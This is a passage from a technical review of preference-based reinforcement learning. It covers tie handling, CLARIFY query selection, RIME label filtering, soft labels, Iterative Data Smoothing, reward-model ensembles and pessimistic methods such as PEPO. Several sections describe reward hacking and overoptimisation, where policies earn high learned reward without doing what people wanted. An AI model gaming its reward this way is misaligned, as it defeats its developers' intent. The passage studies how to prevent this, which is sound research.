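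Researchers differ on whether to drop ties or keep them as halves. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, drop them because they see no signal in ties for telling behaviours apart. But a tie is evidence that the gap between two behaviours is small, which can help correct a reward model that exaggerates it. Cheng and colleagues keep ties as halves. They also compared an error-free labeller with one who declares a tie whenever two returns are close. With ties, the success rate on a hammering task rose from 37% to 53% for PEBBLE but fell from 67% to 44% for another method, MRN. Each figure comes from only five runs, so these results don't settle the question. For the language-model labeller, discarding conflicting answers worked better than keeping them as ties, but those conflicts may have reflected an unreliable labeller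 rather than equally good behaviours.

Another approach is to ask people about pairs that are easier to compare. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, first checked that people struggle to compare clips with similar returns. As the difference in return between two clips grew, people were willing to label more pairs, and their answers matched the true reward more often.

CLARIFY works with a fixed dataset of behaviour. A network turns each segment into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training moves two embeddings apart if a labeller could tell the segments apart, and together if the labeller could not and skipped the pair. Skipped pairs therefore help train the embeddings, even though the reward model doesn't train on them. A second training term keeps the embeddings of preferred segments close to each other, and does the same for rejected segments. CLARIFY then finds the distances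 between embeddings at which clear pairs outnumber unclear ones, and draws most new pairs from those distances.

In the main tests, a simulated labeller skipped any pair whose true returns differed by less than half the average return of a segment. On a dial-turning task, 76% of CLARIFY's pairs were clear enough to label. The figure was 32% for OPRL, which chooses the pairs that several reward models disagree about most. The trained policies succeeded 78% and 57% of the time. Mu and colleagues also ran a small test with people on a walking task, with 100 queries in each of three runs:

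| | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that people were willing to label | 63% | 53% |
| Labels that matched the true reward | 87% | 67% |
| Final return | 421 | 266 |

Choosing only the very clearest pairs reduced success from 78% to 61% on dial-turning and from 68% to 49% on another task, which Mu and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety among the pairs. Although clear pairs lead to fewer guesses, they may also contribute to overestimation because they produce fewer of the ties and split votes that keep learned gaps small. The experiments measured returns and success rates, so they can't show whether the learned gaps became more accurate.

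### Which moment earned the label?

A preference label covers a whole segment, and the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on each segment's total reward. Suppose labellers prefer segments of jumping to segments of standing still at a rate that implies a gap of 3 in total reward, and every jumping segment has 49 steps of crouching and one step of take-off. One reward model gives take-off a reward of 3 and crouching 0. Another gives take-off 0 and each step of crouching 3/49, or about 0.061. Both fit the labels equally well.

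Over a 1,000-step episode, a robot that keeps crouching and jumping earns a total reward of 60 from either model. A robot that only crouches earns 0 from the first model and 61 from the second, so training with the second model produces a robot that never jumps.

The second model rates a jump and a clip of nothing but crouching almost equally, so comparing the two would expose the mistake. Testing on more clips in which crouching always leads to a jump would not expose it, so a reward model can predict held-out labels well and still reward the wrong step. Shorter clips leave fewer ways to divide the credit among steps, but they also give the labeller less context.

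Credit also moves when people judge by regret instead of summed reward. Write V\*(s) for the best expected return from state s, and Q\*(s, a) for the best expected return after taking action a there. The difference

$$A^*(s, a) = Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s)$$

is called the optimal advantage. It is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. A segment's regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed.

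*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) examines what happens when labels reflect regret but the algorithm treats them as judgements of summed reward. In its grid world, each step costs 1 until the agent reaches a goal. The agent takes two steps towards the goal in one clip and two steps away from it in another. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. But the second clip has a regret of 4, because the agent wastes two steps moving away and needs two more to return, so labellers who judge by regret choose the first clip 98% of the time.

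A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those labels scores the first clip 4 higher than the second, although their true summed rewards are equal. This is a large overestimate by the usual definition, but it still teaches the agent to head for the goal because the algorithm has learned the advantage. Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged, because the highest available score in every state is 0 and the agent gets it by taking the best action each time. In their experiments, agents learned faster from the estimated advantage than from the true reward.

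This is risky because equal-length comparisons leave a constant undetermined, and that constant can again make avoiding the goal more rewarding than reaching it. If an agent can earn a positive total by going round in a loop, it will never finish the task. If every loop has a negative total, it will always finish, even when it would do better to carry on. Knox and colleagues compared this use of the scores with taking the highest-scoring action at each step. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the loop totals correctly predicted which approach did better.

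A partial remedy is to include segments that continue past the end of the episode, where every step has a reward of 0. This moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. A chatbot trained on one response at a time avoids the problem because it has no later rewards to collect, and the response with the highest advantage also has the highest score.

Regret doesn't fully explain human judgement either. In their earlier paper, Knox and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes people can recognise good decisions, which is less true of people with little expertise in the task.

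### Filters that trust the reward model

RIME is meant to remove careless errors while the reward model trains. For each label, it takes the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the labeller's choice, so a surprising label gets a high number. RIME reverses the label if this number exceeds 3 ln 10 (about 6.9), which means the model gave that choice a chance of less than one in a thousand. It trains on labels with numbers below a second, lower threshold and leaves out those in between.

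The lower threshold is

$$-\ln \rho + 0.5\rho + \beta s$$

where ρ is the largest loss on a trusted label in the last update, s is the standard deviation of the numbers, and β falls from 3 to 1 during training. If ρ is 0.1 and s is 0.5, RIME at first leaves out labels to which the model gives less than a 2% chance, and later those below 6%. It is more lenient early on because the robot's behaviour is still changing and correct labels can surprise the model.

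Cheng and colleagues tested RIME with several label error rates up to 30%. Averaged over these rates, RIME's success rate on a button-pressing task was 86%, compared with 50% for PEBBLE, and its return on Quadruped was 416, compared with 209 for PEBBLE. The two methods did equally well on Cheetah. The researchers also had five students with no robotics background give 100 labels for Hopper's backflip. Nearly 40% of these labels conflicted with a hand-written backflip reward, but RIME still learned to do repeated backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

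A filter like this can entrench an early mistake. Suppose a few lucky wins have made the predicted reward for flopping 5 higher than for hopping. The reward model then assigns a probability of 0.7% to a correct label favoring hopping, so RIME discards it. If the gap reaches 8, RIME reverses the correct label and counts it as another win for flopping.

RIME's protection against this is a warm start. While the robot explores before labelling begins, as in PEBBLE, the reward model learns to predict how unfamiliar each state is. The filter therefore starts with a model that has learned something about the robot's behaviour instead of one with random weights. Cheng and colleagues tested the parts separately, with five runs for each figure:

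| | Walker return, 10% errors | Walker return, 30% errors | Button-press success, 10% errors | Button-press success, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 749 | 431 | 93% | 22% |
| Warm start only | 821 | 483 | 93% | 26% |
| Filtering and reversing only | 688 | 457 | 97% | 65% |
| Both | 909 | 741 | 100% | 80% |

On Walker with 10% errors, filtering and reversing labels without a warm start did worse than using no filter, as we would expect from entrenchment. But the difference of 61 is small compared with the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of 123 and 148. Without a warm start, the filter helped a great deal on the button-pressing robot, which had at least 10,000 labels compared with Walker's 500 or 1,000. Entrenchment therefore seems most likely when labels are scarce.

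It is also unclear how the warm start helps. Unfamiliar states aren't necessarily good ones, so the initial reward model could be wrong about the task. The warm start also lets the robot keep its critic from the exploration phase, which reduces the drop in performance when preference learning begins. Some of the benefit may come from keeping the critic rather than from better filtering.

*Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an older method for language models, in which ten reward models are trained on the same dialogue data in different random orders. The paper defines a pair's preference strength as the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, averaged over the ten models. This average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, so the models on average scored the rejected response higher even though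 they had trained on those labels. In one such pair, with a preference strength of −5.86, a user asked how to study efficiently, and the labeller chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of advice.

To check the scores, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels on 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest preference strength, 54% of those near zero and 16% of those with the lowest. Reward models trained only on the fifth of the data with the lowest preference strength did worse than chance on unseen pairs.

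The method then replaces each label with a soft label, the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for the pair's preference strength. The label for "That's a tough one" falls from 1 to 0.003, almost a complete reversal. A pair with a strength of 0 gets a label of 0.5, a tie. But the loss on each pair is now lowest when the new model reproduces the ten models' average gap, so it inherits any inflation in that average. Voting doesn't remove a bias that all the labellers share, because all ten models learn it from the same data. GPT-4 may share some of these biases too, which would make its agreement less reassuring.

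### Errors that depend on the clips

Tests of filters usually spread errors evenly over all pairs, but people make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Li and colleagues simulated several uneven patterns of error and trained robots with RIME, using 1,000 labels on Walker and Cheetah and 4,000 on Quadruped. The table shows final returns when 30% of the labels were wrong, averaged over five runs.

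| Where the errors fall | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all pairs | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Clips that differ in the force applied at the joints | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs the reward model scores almost equally | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar clips that the model also scores almost equally | 369 | 295 | 156 |
| Clips that differ in force but have almost equal scores | 338 | 403 | 130 |
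| Pairs where the wrong answer best fits the model's predictions | 550 | 408 | 85 |

The hybrid patterns, which combine a feature of the clips with the reward model's uncertainty, usually did the most damage. Li and colleagues tested three of them (the third uses a neural network to measure similarity), and in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and error rate, one of the three had the lowest return. This result is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the researchers tried several settings for the force-based hybrid at each error rate and reported the ones they judged best. Without that hybrid, one of the other two still had the lowest return in 7 of the 12 combinations.

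RIME's filter is unlikely to catch labeling errors on pairs with almost equal scores. If the predicted gap is near zero, either label has a surprise value of about 0.7, which is usually too low for the filter to flag. Errors on similar clips are often less harmful, because similar clips tend to have similar true rewards.

The last row of the table is the most direct test of entrenchment, because it places the errors where the reward model's predictions already tend toward the wrong label. On three robot-arm tasks, this pattern had the lowest return in 9 of 12 combinations. With 30% errors, the return on button-pressing was 714, compared with 2,782 when the errors were spread evenly. But on Walker this pattern was less harmful than evenly spread errors at every error rate, so the damage depends on the task. The pattern is also artificial, because creating it requires knowing the correct answers.

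PEBBLE, which doesn't filter labels, sometimes did better than RIME, which does. On Cheetah, with a 40% error rate and the errors concentrated on similar clips with almost equal scores, PEBBLE's return was 280 and RIME's was 0.04. But on Quadruped, with a 10% error rate and the errors evenly spread, RIME earned 575 and PEBBLE 268. SURF, which creates extra labels from its own reward model's predictions, often did worst on Cheetah. Li and colleagues suggest that it amplifies the original mistakes.

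A developer who knows which comparisons labellers tend to get wrong can get better results by training on the others. In Walker, Li and colleagues placed errors on pairs of similar clips and trained RIME only on the least similar half of the pairs. This version outperformed the standard one at error rates of 30% and 40%. In practice, the developer would first have to find out what kind of mistakes the labellers make.

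The overall error rate is a poor guide to how much wrong labels will harm the policy. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to label pairs of pictures for a task of balancing a pole on a cart. The model was wrong 46% of the time, but the policy trained on its labels scored −201, while the same rate of evenly spread errors led to −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of nearly identical pictures. A labeller who guesses on 90% of pairs and is wrong on only 8% of the rest also has an error rate of 46%, but still gives useful answers on the pairs where the difference matters.

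On a harder task, moving a football into a goal with a robot arm, three models of different sizes mislabelled 30% to 46% of pairs, and none of the policies trained on their labels solved the task. Some mistakes were again on pairs of similar pictures, but in one pair the ball was already in the goal and the model described it as out of view.

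## Fitting the reward model: soft labels, ensembles and pessimistic estimates

A developer who can't afford more labels can still change how the reward model learns from existing ones. When one response beats another in a single comparison and no other label contradicts that result, the usual fit widens the gap between their rewards without limit. There are three remedies: soft labels treat each preference as less than certain, ensembles compare several reward models, and pessimistic estimates lower scores that rest on little evidence.

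### Softening a label

A soft label counts the winner of a comparison as 1 − ε instead of 1, and the loser as ε instead of 0. If the model's predicted probability for the winner is P = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the reward gap, the loss on the label is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log P - \varepsilon\log(1-P)$$

Its slope with respect to d is P − (1 − ε), which reaches zero when P = 1 − ε. This happens at

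$$d = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The best-fitting gap is therefore 2.20 for ε = 0.1 and 4.60 for ε = 0.01.

Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation*, use this rule in SEER, a preference-learning method for robots and games. They soften the labels for clear preferences and leave ties at one half. They do this because fitting a hard label exactly would require an infinite gap between the two predicted rewards, and they expect the resulting overfitting to be worst when the range of possible actions is very large. SEER also trains a more cautious critic, so we can't tell from its overall results how much the soft labels contribute.

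The drawback is that pairs with a unanimous record generally end up with the same learned gap, whatever the true gap is. Suppose a labeller has preferred a hop to a flop once (true gap 1) and a backflip to a different flop once (true gap 5). With ε = 0.1, both learned gaps are 2.20, which is 1.2 too large for the first pair and 2.8 too small for the second. Overlapping comparisons preserve a little more information about the size of the gaps. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, once each, the best fit puts A 1.63 above B, B 1.63 above C, and A 3.27 above C.

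With soft labels, the learned gap is also the same 2.20 after one win or a hundred straight wins, whereas under weight decay it grows with the number of wins. When a pair has a mixed record, softening shrinks the learned gap just as random labelling errors do. If 10% random errors have already reduced a gap of 3 to 1.83, softening the labels by 0.1 reduces it to 1.32.

Softening every label equally also doesn't stop the reward model from overrating an option that won by chance. In the earlier example with three options, a single win over option 1 would still put worthless option 3 ahead by 2.20, and the policy would still choose it. A better rule would soften labels more where there are fewer of them.

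### Iterative Data Smoothing

Zhu and colleagues designed Iterative Data Smoothing (IDS) to do this without counting comparisons. It starts with hard labels and repeats two steps in each epoch, or pass through the data:

1. Adjust the reward model slightly to fit the current labels. A step size α controls how far it moves.
2. Move each label a fraction β of the way towards the probability P that the reward model now predicts.

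The second step replaces each label y with

$$(1-\beta)\,y + \beta P$$

Because the loss averages over the whole dataset, a pair's reward gap moves at a speed proportional to its share of the comparisons, while its labels move at speed β however rare the pair is. The labels of a rarely compared pair therefore drift towards a tie before the gap has grown much, whereas the gap of a common pair reaches its proper size before the labels have changed much.

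This example uses a dataset of 1,000 comparisons with α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, and assumes that the first step adjusts the gap between two scores directly. A flop has beaten a hop in their only comparison, and both start with equal scores. In the first epoch, the gap grows by 0.00005 and the label falls by 0.0005 from 1. After 1,000 epochs, the label is about 0.69 and the gap is 0.03. The label eventually settles at 0.51 and the gap at 0.05. For a pair that supplies nearly all the comparisons, the gap moves almost 1,000 times faster and is close to its final value after about 200 epochs.

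The final gap has a simple formula when the steps are small. Let η be α times the pair's share of the dataset, and μ the share of its comparisons that A won. Each change in the pair's average label is −β/η times the change in its gap, so both stop moving when

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} + \frac{\beta}{\eta}\,d = \mu$$

The same gap would minimise the pair's average loss plus a penalty of βd²/(2η), so for an isolated pair IDS works much like weight decay. The table compares IDS with the other kinds of label, using the same dataset size and step sizes as above.

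| A's record against B | Gap with hard labels | Gap with ε = 0.1 | Gap with IDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 win | no finite value | 2.20 | 0.05 |
| 5 wins | no finite value | 2.20 | 0.22 |
| 100 wins | no finite value | 2.20 | 1.63 |
| 731 wins, 269 losses | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

In the IDS algorithm that Zhu and colleagues publish, every comparison has its own label. Once all the labels match the model's predictions, neither the model update nor the label update changes anything, whatever the reward gaps are. Zhu and colleagues also state a theorem that, with unlimited data, IDS can come to rest only when all rewards are equal. If that held for the published algorithm, IDS would work only if the developer chose step sizes that let the gaps for well-covered pairs settle long before the labels drift. But the proof uses a different labelling scheme, which gives each pair a single label and reverses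 it for the comparisons that went the other way. Step sizes still matter in the published algorithm, because β/η determines how far each pair's reward gap moves before the updates stop.

IDS protects against lucky wins by largely ignoring rare comparisons, but this means it also largely ignores deserved wins that are rare, such as the first clip of a successful backflip, which will have only one comparison behind it. A rarely compared behaviour also keeps roughly its initial score, so IDS won't correct a new network that happens to overrate it. In the first sessions of a training run, every pair is rare, so there are no well-covered pairs to learn from.

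Zhu and colleagues first tested IDS on choices among 10 or 20 options, using 60 comparisons. With both the ordinary fit and a version that subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each score, the loss on the true preferences eventually rose, and policies trained on the scores overoptimised. With IDS, the loss kept falling, and the policy reached the best possible reward once the limit on its KL divergence was loose enough. This evidence is weak because it comes from a single random seed and, as the researchers note, the results depend heavily on which comparisons are sampled.

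Their language-model test is more informative. The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward and relabelled a public set of dialogue comparisons by sampling labels from its Bradley–Terry probabilities. They then fitted smaller reward models, of 125 million to 3 billion parameters, to those labels. The ordinary fit began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the loss with IDS continued to fall. When policies were trained on these models, the true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps with the ordinary fit but kept rising with IDS. On a second dataset, of summaries, the two fits had similar losses, but the resulting policies still differed clearly in true reward.

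These experiments used β = 0.7, which changes the labels much faster than in the small test. If the reward model gives a labeller's choice a probability of 0.2 after the first epoch, the label drops from 1 to 0.44 and now favours the other answer. That can entrench an early mistake, as RIME's filter can. Zhu and colleagues found that a bad label update could hurt the model, and that going back to the best saved version at the end of each epoch helped. They also tried a variant of IDS that keeps the labels fixed and gives less weight to pairs with similar scores. In theory it can converge to the true rewards, but in preliminary tests it did worse and overfitted.

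The random labels in these tests contained no bias towards a feature such as length. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias, as well as chance, may contribute to overoptimisation, but their experiments can't show whether IDS would help with bias.

### Several reward models at once

An ensemble is a group of reward models fitted to the same task. If the models give a behaviour different scores, at least one must be wrong. Here are invented scores from five models for two responses to one prompt.

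| | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Response B | 1, 1, 2, 2, 6 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.68 |

B has the higher mean only because one model gives it a 6. Taking the minimum score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean, puts A ahead.

The scores from an ensemble's reward models need a common zero before they are combined. Preference labels determine only the differences between a model's scores, so one model's scores could all be 3 lower than the others' without affecting its predictions. The minimum would then nearly always come from that model, and the ensemble would be no better than that model alone. The variance penalty also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling them all makes the variance four times as large.

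Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) describe *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* as the first study of this remedy for training language models. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true reward, and used it to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels. They then trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on identical data. The five models differed only in the order in which they received the data and in the random starting weights of the layer that produces the score.

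The researchers then drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. All three ways of combining scores improved the true reward over the average result from a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with the reversed ones. The minimum and the variance penalty did not lead to overoptimisation, but the mean did when there were reversed labels. Coste and colleagues point out that if even one model greatly overrates a response, the mean can still reward a policy for producing it.

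Ensembles helped less when the researchers trained a policy on the scores. Taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalising variance reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty. The gains persisted with larger reward models and more labels, so in these tests ensembles provided a benefit that scaling alone did not.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a more cautious conclusion, which they put in their paper's title, *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means earning a high learned reward without doing what people wanted. Herding occurs when the models in an ensemble make the same mistake, so disagreement between them doesn't reveal it.

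Suppose each model's error on a response has one part that all the models share and one part of its own, both with a standard deviation of 1. A single model's total error then has a standard deviation of 1.41. Averaging five models reduces this to 1.10, and averaging a thousand reduces it to 1.00, but averaging more models won't reduce it further because they all share the remaining error. Taking the minimum of five lowers every response's score by about 1.16 on average, so a response with a shared error of +2 is still overrated by 2 relative to a response with no shared error.

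Models that learn from the same labels are bound to share some errors. If the dataset contains one comparison that a flop won by chance, all five models learn to score flops above hops, and they differ only in the size of the gap. Training each model on different labels would confine that comparison to one model, but Coste and colleagues decided against this because reward models trained on less data were less accurate.

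Ensembles also need more memory and computation than a single reward model, even when each member is a small set of weights added to a shared language model. For this reason, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues for estimating uncertainty from one trained reward model instead.

*PIRA* (Xue, 2025) averages scores in a way that takes fewer computing resources. It puts an instruction to evaluate the answer before each question and answer, and averages the scores over six versions of the instruction. For each version, it also averages 12 passes through the final scoring layer, with a different random part of the layer switched off each time. The 12 passes add only about 7% to the running time because the rest of the network runs once per version, but the six instructions multiply the computation by six.

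With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PIRA raised accuracy on one set of human preferences from 64.3% to 75.5%. Adding a single instruction raised it to 73.0%. The averaging mainly made the results more consistent, reducing their standard deviation from 1.6 to 0.7. Xue also added the instruction to WARM, an earlier method that averages the weights of several versions of a reward model. PIRA's average accuracy across six datasets was then at most half a percentage point higher than WARM's, and slightly lower on the smallest of the four language models.

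Xue then trained policies on the scores, using a larger reward model to measure the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell with an ordinary reward model, but kept rising with PIRA. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the averaging. PIRA's scores all come from one set of trained weights, and PIRA doesn't lower a score when the passes disagree, so an error in those weights is likely to remain in the averaged score.

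### Assuming the worst

Pessimism, in its exact form, means choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable reward consistent with the labels. Let C be the set of reward functions that fit the labels nearly as well as the best one does, and J_R(π) the average reward that policy π earns under R. A pessimist chooses the policy that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{R \in C}\ \left[J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

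where π_ref is a reference policy. The formula needs a reference because labels determine only differences in reward.

In the example with three options, suppose option 3 has won its only comparison with option 1. Option 3 could still be much worse. If C includes every reward function whose loss is within 1.92 of the minimum, a conventional cut-off for 95% confidence, option 3's reward may be as much as 1.76 below option 1's. With option 1 as the reference, the pessimistic choice is therefore option 1, which is also the right one.

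The labels should cover the reference well. If option 3 were the reference, the labels would not rule out its being infinitely better than option 1, so the pessimistic method would keep choosing option 3. Limiting the size of rewards makes this effect less extreme.

Searching over all plausible reward functions is rarely practical, so most methods subtract an uncertainty estimate from each score. The penalised version in Zhu and colleagues' first test subtracts more from options with fewer comparisons. Earlier theory shows that the resulting policy approaches the best one as labels accumulate, provided that the rewards are bounded and the best option keeps a minimum share of the comparisons. The researchers suggest that the penalised version failed in their test because the rewards were unbounded. This is plausible, since a finite penalty can't offset a score that grows without limit. They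 also note that exact uncertainty is difficult to calculate for neural networks and takes a lot of computation.

### An ensemble without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference labels without fitting a separate reward model. It relies on a fact about training with a KL penalty of weight b: the best policy multiplies the reference's probability for each response by e^(R/b) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Rearranging this gives

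$$R = b\,\log\frac{\pi(\text{response})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{response})} + \text{a constant for the prompt}$$

The constant cancels when two responses answer the same prompt, so DPO can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss. An unopposed win has the same effect as before, except that it now directly increases the probability of the winning response relative to the losing one. With b = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 makes the ratio of their probabilities about 22,000 times what it was under the reference policy.

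*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEPO, a method that adds pessimism to DPO. PEPO splits the labels into separate subsets and trains one copy of the language model on each, using a small set of added weights. Its loss is slightly more conservative than DPO's, so a smaller gap is enough to explain a win. To answer a prompt, PEPO takes the lowest probability any copy gives each response, after a correction for the prompt, and rescales these minimums to sum to 1.

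Suppose, leaving out the correction, that three copies give a sound response probabilities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.28, and a lucky one 0.60, 0.05 and 0.04. The minimums are 0.25 and 0.04. PEPO can't list all responses to calculate the rescaled probabilities, so it draws a response from a single copy and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that copy's probability. If it draws from the first copy, it accepts the sound response 83% of the time and the lucky one 7% of the time. When the copies' probabilities overlap very little, PEPO needs many draws to accept a response.

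Barla and colleagues prove a limit on how far PEPO can fall short of any policy chosen for comparison. With high probability, the shortfall is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{*}\, e^{R_{\max}}\, X A^{2}}{N}}$$

leaving out logarithmic and smaller factors. N is the number of labels, X the number of possible prompts, A the number of possible responses, and R_max the upper limit on rewards. C\* measures how well the data cover the comparison policy. If there is one prompt and that policy always gives a response that makes up 10% of the data, C\* is 10. If the response makes up 0.1% of the data, C\* is 1,000. Ordinary DPO's guarantees depend instead on the policy that the data cover worst, even if no one would want to use it.

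Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO have similar guarantees, but they require knowledge of the process that generated the responses. PEPO doesn't, which is useful when the responses come from a company's private model. Its guarantee assumes finite numbers of prompts and responses, bounded rewards, and labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model. The number of labels needed to keep the shortfall below a given level grows with the square of the number of possible responses, so the guarantee is almost useless for a real chatbot. The theorem also requires an unrealistic number of copies, such as 43 for 100 prompts, 10 responses and a 5% chance of failure.

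The experiments used far fewer copies. Barla and colleagues trained several language models on UltraFeedback, a dataset with responses from many models, and measured how often each trained model beat its starting version. DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off with only two or three copies. At each method's best epoch, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with a Llama model, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two earlier pessimistic methods. With a Mistral model, it won 87.2%, compared with 82.8% and 72.4%.

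Adding more copies made two of the models worse because each copy learned from fewer labels. Stopping DPO when its loss on unseen labels was lowest didn't select the version with the best win rate, so it was no substitute for PEPO. In the main experiments, PEPO applied the minimum to one token at a time, which was faster than accepting or rejecting whole responses but gave slightly different results from those the theory describes. PEPO doesn't produce a single trained network, so a developer can't easily continue training from its output.

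### What caution costs

Suppose one option has an estimated reward of 1.5 with an uncertainty of 0.8, and another has an estimate of 1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.1. Subtracting the uncertainty from each estimate gives pessimistic scores of 0.7 and 0.9, so the second option ranks higher. If the uncertainties are the standard deviations of independent, normally distributed errors, and nothing else is known about the options, the first option has about a 73% chance of being better, and choosing the second loses 0.5 of reward on average.

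The uncertain option would win if the penalty's weight were below about 0.71 units. Coste and colleagues report that their variance penalty worked well over a range of weights, but that taking the minimum, which has no weight to tune, can reduce performance by being too cautious.

Pessimism makes more sense when high estimates are often too high by chance. Suppose a developer knows that true rewards for options of this kind average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. An option with an estimate of 1.5 and an uncertainty of 0.8 then has an expected true reward of 1.5/1.64, or 0.91. An option with an estimate of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.1 has an expected true reward of 1.0/1.01, or 0.99, so the cautious choice is better on average. High estimates are often too high when a policy searches through thousands of behaviours for the highest score, because the search favours overestimates.

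### Matching the remedy to the cause

When scarce labels inflate a reward, soft labels keep the reward gap finite, and IDS keeps it small until there is more evidence. Ensembles help most if their members learn from different labels, but splitting a small dataset makes each member less accurate. With only a few dozen labels, it may be better to collect more labels for the same kinds of behaviour than to divide the existing ones among several models.

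None of these methods corrects a bias that labellers share. In the earlier example, labellers' taste for dramatic movement made the reward for flopping seem 1 higher than for hopping, when it was really 1 lower. Softening the labels by 0.1 reduces the learned gap from 1 to 0.78, so flopping still gets the higher reward. Every member of an ensemble learns the same preference. After 1,000 comparisons, even a pessimistic method would put the gap between about 0.86 and 1.14, which excludes the true value of −1. The developer needs different evidence, such as labels from people without that taste or comparisons between clips with equal amounts of movement.

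Soft labels and IDS act only on pairs that someone has compared, so poor coverage requires pessimistic estimates. An ensemble can help if its members disagree about unfamiliar behaviour, but similar networks may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. If longer answers won most of the labelled comparisons, for example, every member may give a very high score to an answer ten times longer than any in the data. A penalty based on distance from the labelled behaviour would lower that score, but it would also penalise good behaviour that nobody had compared. PEPO's guarantee is likewise weak for any policy that the data barely cover, and finding out whether such a policy is good requires new comparisons that include its behaviour.

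## Measuring overestimation against true returns

Most tests of these remedies report only how well the trained policy did. A poor return could result from the learned reward overrating some behaviour or from the policy failing to learn from a good reward. To tell these causes apart, a researcher has to score the same behaviour with both the learned and the true reward. That requires choosing something to serve as the true reward, putting both rewards on one scale, deciding whose behaviour to score, and reporting the error with its sign and uncertainty.

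### What to use as the truth

In simulated tasks, a scripted labeller usually compares segments by the simulator's own reward. The reward model trains only on the labels, so the researcher can use the simulator's reward afterwards to check it. This check is exact and requires almost no extra work, but a scripted labeller has none of the biases that people share.

Experiments on language models often use a larger reward model, called a gold model, in place of human judgment, as Gao and colleagues did. But both models can make the same mistake. If both give the same extra reward for length, comparing their scores won't show that long answers are overestimated.

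Fresh human comparisons come closest to what the labels should reflect. People choose between the trained policy's behaviour and a reference, and the researcher checks the reward model's predictions against their choices. Suppose the reward model scores every trained response 3 above its reference, which predicts a 95% win rate, but people choose the trained response in only 73 of 100 pairs. That win rate implies a reward gap of about 1.0, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.44, so the reward model overstates the gap by about 2.

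If the predicted gaps vary, the researcher should average the predicted probabilities instead of the gaps. If the gap is 0 on half the pairs and 6 on the other half, the average gap is 3, but the predicted win rate is 75%, so an observed rate of 73% would not suggest overestimation.

### Putting both rewards on one scale

Returns, unlike win rates, have no built-in scale. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, a developer has to impose a normalisation or use the reward model only for ranking.

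Suppose three reference trajectories have learned returns of 10, 20 and 30, and true returns of 100, 200 and 300. A trained policy has a learned return of 50 and a true return of 320. On the references, each unit of learned return corresponds to 10 units of true return, so a learned return of 50 predicts a true return of 500, an excess of 180 over the policy's actual true return.

A least-squares line fitted to all four points is 5.37 times the learned return plus 82.3. It predicts 351 for the trained policy, which reduces the excess to about 31.

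| Behaviour | Learned return | True return | Excess, scale from references only | Excess, scale from all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | 10 | 100 | 0 | +36 |
| Reference 2 | 20 | 200 | 0 | −10 |
| Reference 3 | 30 | 300 | 0 | −57 |
| Trained policy | 50 | 320 | +180 | +31 |

The second fit includes the policy's inflated score, so that score affects the scale used to measure its own inflation. The errors of a least-squares line with an intercept also add up to zero on the points used to fit it, so the average error would be zero however inflated the learned returns were. Here the fit makes the worst reference look more overrated than the trained policy. The researcher should therefore set the scale using only the references before scoring the policy.

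The policy earned 20 more than the best reference, but its learned return implied a gain of 200. The excess of 180 is the difference between these gains, and it doesn't mean that the policy got worse.

The conversion is itself uncertain because a learned return of 50 lies well outside the references' range of 10 to 30. If each of the four true returns has a standard error of 10, the excess of 180 has a standard error of about 24. References with a wider range of returns would reduce this error and show whether the relationship is still a straight line at 50, which the three current references can't establish.

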